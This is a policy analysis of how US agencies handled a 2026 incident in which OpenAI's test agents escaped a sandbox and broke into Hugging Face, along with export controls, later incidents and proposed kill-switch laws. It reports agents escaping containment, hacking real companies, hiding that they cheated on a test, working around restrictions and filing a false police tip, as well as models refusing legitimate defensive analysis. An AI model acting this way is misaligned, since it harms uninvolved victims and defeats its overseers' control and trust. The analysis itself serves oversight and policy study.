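Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but canceled at the last minute, saying it might weaken America's lead in AI. He signed a revised version on June 2. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that some in the industry had wanted 14 days and that the final version added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted.

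The table shows the main roles set out in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Body | Role under the June order |
|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws; designs the testing arrangements jointly with NSA and CISA |
| NSA | Helps to design the tests; its director decides which models are powerful enough for the program to cover |
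| CISA | Helps to design the tests; issues directives to civilian agencies and helps operators of infrastructure get defensive tools |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Gives advice on the tests |
| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order made testing voluntary, and Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the testing section authorized a licensing requirement for new models. The classified tests measure how good a model is at hacking, not how reliably it follows instructions. A weaker model might attack on its own more often than a highly skilled one, so the NSA could learn which models would be most dangerous if they took hostile action, but not which ones were likely to.

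The order's instruction to prosecutors, like the hacking law it cites, is written for cases in which a person is responsible. It covers anyone who uses AI to get into a computer illegally or employs an AI agent for that purpose. The order does not assign anyone to handle a break-in that an AI agent commits without being asked to.

Even for testing, the three agencies in charge had weaknesses. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had been without a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The Treasury knew the threats to banks well but had little experience of AI risks elsewhere. It was also unclear what would happen if the testers and the company still disagreed at the end of the 30 days, though the company could apparently go ahead because the program was voluntary.

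### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although the order had given the department only an advisory role in testing. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could have access to either model. Fable 5 was the version that Anthropic had released to the public, with extra safeguards. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

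Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were unavailable by late that evening.

The government was worried about misuse. Another American company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking skills. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a clear and fair process.

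Congress had given Commerce this power for a different purpose, to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce regularly sends such private letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. These letters usually restrict sales to a few named buyers, but the letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner.

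The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) shows that Commerce had to stretch its authority in other ways too. Commerce had apparently never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked it. One of the letter's two legal grounds, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, was an odd basis for restricting a Canadian.

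One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, soon sued to overturn the directive. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce ended the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of government decisions.

The episode showed that an agency could get a company to switch off a widely used AI model within hours. No agency had managed anything similar in the exercises, and the players had doubted that the government could arrange a targeted shutdown. But Commerce was dealing with one cooperative company that controlled its own servers, and Commerce acted on a tip from another company rather than its own monitoring.

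Export controls would also have been poorly suited to dealing with hostile action by an AI system, because they restrict who may have access to a model. Anthropic could have complied with the letter and still run both models for its American employees. If an agent working for those employees had attacked a hospital in Ohio, no foreign person would have gained access to the model, so Commerce would have had no reason under the letter to intervene.

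## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, tested against each agency's mandate

The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on June 30, 2026. Little more than a week later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The test was meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could hack inside a closed environment. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in, though nobody had told them to attack a real company.

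*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls the break-in the first publicly known case in which AI models attacked an uninvolved company on their own from start to finish. The case shows which American agencies could have dealt with such an attack and what each lacked.

### The escape and the attack

OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment with tightly restricted access to anything outside it. The company had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that served the sandbox.

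Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in (reported in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had also spent days trying to hide that they were cheating on the test.

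The damage was limited. The agents took some internal data and private code, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with its public models and data. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), a Hugging Face employee noticed that the agents had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result.

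The table draws on the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and IAPS.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 27 | A security alert led OpenAI to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, repaired it and resumed testing | OpenAI's incident responders |
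| July 8–9 | Agents escaped to the internet again | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test | OpenAI, which had not yet linked it to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies found that they were investigating the same incident | Both companies |
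| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

Covino and colleagues date OpenAI's discovery of the escape to July 18 or 19. OpenAI's later technical report dates the alert to July 19. By either date, the agents had been loose for well over a week and the attack on Hugging Face had been over for at least five days.

### Who told whom

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told local police before it knew who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had heard about the attack. These accounts are compatible, since Hugging Face could have told both the police and the FBI. But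 the FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked about it.

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public announcement. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had obtained any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled some of them because it had found that an attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realized that the attack and its agents' activity were the same incident.

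OpenAI's account of its initial response names its outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research groups and the affected businesses, but no government agency, though OpenAI may still have told one. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed by July 23 and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). On July 31 the chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee and its senior Democrat requested a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

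The FBI has not said when it learned of the attack, who told it or what it did next. It had announced no investigation by September 24, when the Associated Press published *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Neither Hugging Face's first announcement nor OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions CISA, CAISI, the NSA or Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. Any of these four may have helped without publicity.

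### The four-part test

The threat here is an AI agent that runs on one American company's computers and breaks into another company without anyone ordering it to. The table applies the ownership test to the agencies as they stood in July 2026.

| Body | Duty | Information | Authority | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | To pursue whoever carries out a serious cyberattack | Heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed its own part, according to Reuters | Could investigate and search with a warrant, but perhaps had no crime to charge | Skilled investigators, who would need OpenAI's help to stop the agents |
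| CISA | To help victims of cyberattacks | Depended on a company choosing to call | None to enter or shut down OpenAI's systems | A third fewer staff than in early 2025 |
| NSA and Cyber Command | Mainly to deal with foreign adversaries and protect government and military networks | Strong on foreign networks, but not on an American company's tests | Narrow inside the United States | Very strong technical skills |
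| CAISI | To test models that companies submit | Test results, but no view of agents at work inside OpenAI | None to demand a model or stop one | About 30 staff |
| State authorities | To receive reports of catastrophic AI incidents and enforce consumer law | No report due; could demand information afterwards | Could sue, or seek penalties under consumer law | Lawyers and police, but few AI specialists |

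No agency passed the test. The FBI came closest, as it had in 2001, when its weakness was that it had no way to bring its own information together. In 2026 it had a victim, a known source for the attack and the power to collect evidence, but it was unclear whether anyone had committed a crime.

OpenAI came closer to owning the threat than any agency did. It had the authority to stop the test, staff who knew how to stop it and, from July 19, the information it needed. But a company cannot own a threat on the public's behalf if nothing obliges it to tell the public's representatives about it. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule required OpenAI to report incidents involving models it used only internally.

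### The FBI and the question of intent

Until July 21, the break-in looked like an ordinary case for the FBI. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack, but assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used a downloadable model that had none. Once OpenAI came forward, investigators knew where the attack had come from, and the argument for treating it as a crime weakened.

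A charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on what the defendant knew "at the time of the defendant's conduct", according to Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes. The agents were inside Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI's alert came on July 19. If the published dates are right, no one at OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening.

The earlier warnings do not show that OpenAI's staff knew agents were in Hugging Face's computers. The staff knew by July 5 that agents had taken over one of the company's own services, so they had reason to think that agents might misbehave again. This is better evidence of carelessness than of knowledge. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and might decide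 to make an example of one.

Recklessness may still be hard to show. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports that the law professor Ryan Calo described recklessness as going ahead despite being substantially certain that a crime would occur, and that he thought a criminal case was unlikely to succeed. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 after repairing the flaws it knew about. That was a poor decision in hindsight, but it falls well short of Calo's description. A company that received the same alerts today, after a summer of break-ins, would have a weaker excuse.

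Prosecutors cannot avoid the problem by charging the software. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court's position is that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, but its owner might. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert to clients, treated whether a company could itself be liable under that law as an open question.

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that Congress may need to rewrite the act. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, was less sure that a change would help, because laws of this kind are supposed to apply equally to every technology. At the September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning that a company must pay for the harm even if it did not intend it or act carelessly.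 This would avoid the question of intent and give companies a reason to take care, but it would not settle which agency a victim should call.

FBI director Kash Patel told Senator Josh Hawley in September that the bureau should use its resources against people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Taken literally, this excludes the attack on Hugging Face. But Patel was answering a question at a hearing, and Attorney General Todd Blanche had said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

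Intent also matters less for stopping an attack than for punishing it. The FBI can investigate before anyone knows whether there was a crime, and PPD-41 gives it other work in a serious cyber incident, such as finding further victims. This attack had some. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a July 28 update that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack. OpenAI found these itself and said it would tell the services. An investigator with no stake in the outcome might have found the same four accounts, but the public would have had more reason to believe that the list was complete.

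### CISA, the NSA, Cyber Command and CAISI

CISA has the simplest claim to part of the case, because its job is to help victims no matter who or what broke in, but somebody has to call it first. Hugging Face hired outside specialists and did much of the analysis itself, using AI models that sorted through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. It first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, and then switched to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Covino and colleagues want federal agencies and infrastructure operators to have access to the most capable models for defense. Without that access, a CISA team helping a hospital during an attack could meet the same refusals.

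CISA also had no power to stop the attack at its source by ordering OpenAI to end the test. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced that week, would have given that power to CISA's parent department. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos told the September hearing that infrastructure operators needed a clearer federal point of contact during attacks. If experienced operators are unsure whom to call about ordinary hackers, they will probably be at least as unsure when the attacker is an AI agent.

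The NSA and Cyber Command have some of the government's best hackers, but their powers are mainly for use against foreign adversaries. On July 16, nobody knew where the attack had come from, and either agency might reasonably have taken an interest because a foreign government could have been responsible. After OpenAI's announcement five days later, they had much less claim to the case. Their skills would still have been useful, but another agency would have had to ask for their help.

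CAISI knew more about AI models than the other agencies and had an agreement to test OpenAI's before release. However, OpenAI says an internal research prototype did most of the hacking, and that it never meant to release that model. The executive order of June 2026 had set up voluntary testing for models that companies planned to release. Covino and colleagues recommend making clear that this testing also applies when a company starts using a model internally.

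Even a government test of the finished product might not have revealed the danger. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around them when it ran the same test with the software and instructions of its public chatbot. A tester who examined only the finished product could have correctly concluded that it rarely attacked, but the break-in happened in a research setting without the usual restraints.

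*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in October CISA and the NSA led the government's most detailed guidance yet on securing test environments. The guidance addresses the right problem, but companies do not have to follow it.

### Why state law probably required no report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the government, but they set a very high threshold for what counts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, an incident must cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risks. Booth describes the California and New York laws as covering incidents that risk harm on this scale,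 even if it does not happen.

The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody. The company asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power. That amount may not reflect the company's losses, but it is only a tenth of the damage threshold.

A better argument is that the agents' deception should have counted, because they tried to mislead OpenAI about how they had solved the test. But they were hiding that they had cheated, which does little to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Covino and colleagues concluded that the incident probably fell below the thresholds in all three states.

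The stricter reading of California's rule is probably right, since Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI also thought that only the gravest incidents would qualify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes the rule more loosely, as covering unauthorized access or a loss of control that leads to injuries or damage. Stolen code and rebuilt servers are damage in the everyday sense.

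Where California's law does apply, a company has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Covino and colleagues add that the three laws require little more than a summary, so the official who receives it might not learn enough to warn others.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed. OpenAI had also lobbied against California's law in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked the state to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

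A lower threshold that applied only to the break-in would not have helped much, because OpenAI could not report an attack it had not noticed, and it told the public two days after the alert of July 19. The useful report would have covered July 5, when its staff learned that agents had taken control of an internal service. With a 15-day deadline, that report would have been due on July 20, a week after the attack ended. With a 24-hour deadline, it would have been due on July 6, two days before the agents got out again. An official who read it could have asked whether it was wise to restart the tests the next day, but only if asking such questions was part of that official's job.

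States have since turned to consumer protection laws. *Media Monitor* lists Alabama, Montana, a coalition of 15 other states, and California among those demanding information from OpenAI to find out whether it broke them. Lawmakers wrote these laws to catch companies that cheat their customers. The demands may produce useful documents, but an answer that arrives months later will not help a state attorney general stop an agent that is already loose.

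Private lawsuits have a similar limit. Hugging Face chose not to sue, citing a lack of resources. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law and asked the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Even if the group wins, OpenAI will have to detect an agent's escape before it can obey the order.

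### The incidents that followed

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. Meta and Google later reported break-ins by their own models. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the programming site RubyGems in May, incidents OpenAI had not disclosed. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that policymakers did not know how many such incidents there were, because companies might never report many of them.

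On October 9 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

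In one case from July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did no apparent harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

The Philadelphia case would probably fall outside every scheme that requires serious damage or a break-in. The model sent the tip through a public form. No federal agency had an obvious reason to take an interest, and the harm was far below a state threshold. The police had a clear duty to investigate the murders, but they could not know that a program had written the tip until Anthropic told them. If the tip had been believable and named a real person, detectives could have spent those two months investigating someone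 innocent.

### Whether this was a new kind of threat

Some critics think talk of rogue AI distracts from a simpler failure. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype is leading regulators toward the wrong fixes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that OpenAI's was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. She had worked on high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear plants, which engineers often physically disconnect from the internet.

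If the critics are right, the government could set security rules for AI laboratories and require an agency to inspect them without first deciding who should respond to a hostile AI system. Similarly, the FAA could have ordered stronger cockpit doors before 2001 without knowing who the hijackers would be. Such rules and inspections would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But no law governed the security of models that companies used internally, so even on the critics' view, no government agency was responsible for it.

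Better sandboxes also can't seal off agents that need the internet to do their work, such as booking employees' flights. More and more agents need that access, and somebody still has to notice when one of them does harm and decide how to respond.

### The comparison with 2001

OpenAI's early warnings resemble the FBI's in the summer of 2001. In both cases, staff noticed something odd, treated it as a local problem and moved on. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the messages its agents were leaving for one another. Before September 11, the FBI's Phoenix memo passed between analysts who each had more urgent work.

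OpenAI's call to Hugging Face on July 17 resembles an exchange on the morning of September 11, when controllers in Indianapolis asked an Air Force unit at Langley to search for the wreckage of American 77 while fighters at the same base went on alert for New York. In both cases, people dealing with different parts of the same problem were in contact without realizing it was the same problem. But no wall restricted information sharing between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and they connected their two investigations the day after OpenAI's alert.

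Officials in both periods had also prepared for a familiar opponent, whether a hijacker with demands or a hacker who meant to break in. These assumptions were hard to give up because they had worked well for years.

In 2001, however, government agencies held most of the important leads, and reformers could tell them to share. In 2026, a private company held the leads. A meeting of the FBI, CISA and CAISI on July 10 would have achieved nothing, because none of them would have had any reason to know that the AI agents had escaped. The reforms that followed September 11 dealt mainly with how agencies work together, so they offer little help when a private company holds the leads.

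The agencies also had more time than the FAA and NORAD. The September 11 attacks took 109 minutes, whereas OpenAI's agents were loose for more than ten days. An agency with a clear duty could have asked the leading AI companies on July 16 whether any of them had been running such a test, and Hugging Face had already said that the attacker's software resembled a security research tool. An answer that day would have come too late to help Hugging Face, but it could have stopped the agents from breaking further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 and reaching many of its stored passwords and keys.

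The most important difference from the September 11 hijackings is that the attacker had a maker who could be found and could switch it off. OpenAI's responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert of July 19. OpenAI had reported the whole family of prototype models shut down by July 23, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29. Even a cooperative company working on its own machines needed ten days to be sure it had switched everything off.

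This advantage depended on circumstances that may not last. OpenAI controlled the computers that ran the models, and it chose to come forward. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test and, as far as anyone has reported, did not try to set up copies of their models elsewhere. The maker of a downloadable model cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Security experts told Axios in July that such models were only months away from being able to carry out a similar attack. For a week, Hugging Face did not know whether the attack came from a downloadable model. If it had, OpenAI would have had nothing to announce, and the FBI would have had to find the computers running the agents, possibly in several countries, and get permission to shut them down.

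## Attempts to name a responsible body, July to December 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the government shut such agents down. By early December 2026 the White House had created a task force on AI, three agencies had published guidance on agents that escape control, and lawmakers had put forward three more major proposals. None of the bills had become law, and the measures already in effect mostly depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

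### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 as H.R. 9917. The draft of July 13, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), gives the job to the secretary of homeland security, who must act through the director of CISA. It covers a company that

- runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at cloud-computing prices,
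- offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and
- earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

CISA would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that. The bill then lists four kinds of incident. Each counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming here means deliberately provoking a system to find its weaknesses.)

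- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides an ability, an intention or an action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

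Three of the four require no damage. The other sets a threshold of $100 million, compared with $1 billion in the state laws that probably did not oblige OpenAI to report.

In normal times, a covered company would have to keep the technical means to stop its system and cut off users, and to report any incident within 15 days of learning of it. In an emergency, the secretary could order the company to act. The secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending one customer's account to shutting down the whole system. The company would have to preserve its records and the model, warn users, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then verify compliance by audit or inspection.

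A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could also go to a federal appeals court. Breaking the act's rules could cost $2 million a day, and defying an order $20 million a day.

The bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would give the government a power designed for switching off AI models, with a right of appeal. This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic faced in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to get two models switched off. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (press release, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

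The draft would not cover everyone who runs a dangerous agent, because people who run downloaded models would rarely earn $500 million from them. It also includes no money for CISA.

### Would the act have applied in July?

The draft bill dates from the last day of the Hugging Face break-in, three days before Hugging Face announced it, so the drafters can't have had it in mind, although the sponsors say that the bill addresses the problems behind it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* describes the same penalties in the introduced version. Unless the sponsors also rewrote the definitions in the ten days between the draft and the bill's introduction, it is unclear whether the act would have covered the break-in that made it newsworthy.

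The difficulty is the exception for testing. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were taking a structured test throughout and broke into Hugging Face to try to pass it. The government could reply that Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI's sandbox was no longer one after the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would still have an argument.

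The government's reading makes more sense. The exception presumably exists so that companies can safely provoke and study bad behavior, and that reason no longer applies once an agent reaches someone else's computers. Still, a company facing fines of $20 million a day might well challenge that reading in court. Congress could remove the doubt with one sentence ending the exception when an agent affects a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

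Even then, the exception would cover the events of July 5, when the agents were still taking the test inside OpenAI's own systems, so the company probably would not have had to report them when a report would have been most useful.

The draft also does not make clear whether the secretary could give orders about the internal research prototype that did most of the hacking. The act covers a company because of a system it offers to others. OpenAI would qualify through its commercial models, and the secretary could probably then give orders about the prototype too.

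If the act did apply, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 2 or 3, because the company learned of the escape on July 18 or 19. If the deadline was counted from when OpenAI realized that its agents had broken into another company, the report would have been due on August 4. By then the public had known for about two weeks. A detailed report could still have helped, because OpenAI was finding more versions of the prototype to shut down as late as July 29.

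A shutdown order would have added less. When Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, nobody outside OpenAI could have said which company should receive the order, and by the time anyone could, OpenAI was already stopping the test. The inspection afterwards might have found the version that OpenAI missed. In a case like this, the most valuable part of the act may be the power to demand documents and testimony, because CISA could have used it to question every large developer on July 16.

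Fifteen days is also slow compared with other proposals. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

Victims of cyber incidents may soon have to report them faster than developers must. CISA's rule under the 2022 reporting law will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to it within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its September target for finalizing the rule, and on November 10 the rule was still awaiting White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

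If both laws were in force, and a power company and an AI developer learned of the same break-in on the same day, the power company's report could reach CISA 12 days before the developer's. CISA's staff could spend those 12 days helping to repair the power company's network without knowing whose AI agent had broken in or whether it was still running.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House acted next. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on October 4, but did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Four officials lead it:

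- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist

Ruberry adds that the members include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, the former White House "AI czar".

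The task force had its first case within a week. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that form failed to load, it found the real one online and submitted that instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

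The task force responded that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility" from companies, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on October 15, as *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported. Adopting the charter gave the task force 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities in which it must also determine the federal government's responsibility. It asked the president's science advisers for a separate study, part of which will cover "model control and accountability". Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government about break-ins, hacks and other problems. The task force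 did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

The task force therefore has no evident way to compel a company to report. It can only rely on its members' powers. Ferguson's commission can sue a company that deceives its customers, and the Pentagon can stop buying from a company. Clayton's own office coordinates intelligence agencies and cannot give orders to American companies.

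Companies may obey anyway. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, and few companies want to anger a White House that had recently found a way to take two of Anthropic's models offline. But because the warning carries no penalty, a company with something embarrassing to hide could decide to wait.

John Koskinen's Y2K council also relied on others' powers, and it succeeded, but everyone knew what needed repairing. Trump's task force is still deciding what its job is, and CISA is not a member. A Pentagon official will be in charge of the reporting system, although most of the companies and victims so far have been civilian.

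### The Accord

The task force also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises that the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on it.

The promises became more specific in December. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

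These steps could help prevent another break-in. An auditor who saw the alerts of early July might have advised OpenAI not to restart its tests. But the company chooses the auditor, and no official could fine it for ignoring the advice, because its commitment is only moral. The Accord puts more people inside the companies to watch for trouble, but it does not specify whom in government they should tell.

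### The October guidance

Government advice on that point came on October 16, the day after the task force's first meeting, when NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guide to control incidents. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. For example, it recommends that companies restrict agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible, build ways to stop them quickly, and hold drills. Johnson notes that the guide also recommends that senior executives be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. On July 7, such involvement might have made someone at OpenAI think harder before testing resumed.

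The last three practices are to coordinate with the parties affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guide creates channels for notifying NIST, the NSA and CISA. He does not mention the FBI, which PPD-41 puts in charge of pursuing whoever carries out a serious attack. Michael's system will give companies another place to report once it is ready.

Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's network and the agent's developer follows the guide. NIST wants to understand why the agent ignored its limits, the NSA wants to know whether a foreign government planted commands in something the agent read, and CISA wants to protect other hospitals. Each could reasonably assume that one of the others has called the FBI. Responsibility for the two men in Bangkok overlapped in the same way in January 2000.

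The guide has the best definition of the problem so far, and it recommends that companies also learn from near-misses. That definition would have covered the agents that took over OpenAI's internal service in early July, which the Kill Switch Act probably would not have. It also covers the visa applications, which involved no hacking. But companies are free to ignore the guide. The bill carries large fines but leaves out testing, where most of the known incidents began.

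Hoefer points out that a candid report, which shows what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, helps other companies avoid the same mistake but also helps a prosecutor or someone suing the company. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a short report, or none. The Kill Switch Act would exempt companies' reports from public-records laws, but CISA could still use them to seek penalties.

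The guide is also written mainly for developers. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guide tells companies to set up a channel for affected outsiders to contact them, but a hospital that finds an unfamiliar program on its server can't use that channel until it knows whose agent the program is.

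NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2, announced a report on the May workshop and added "unintended actions" to misuse and malfunction as sources of harm. It also listed clarifying responsibilities as future work, but only those of developers, deployers and users.

### Attacks by people with AI agents

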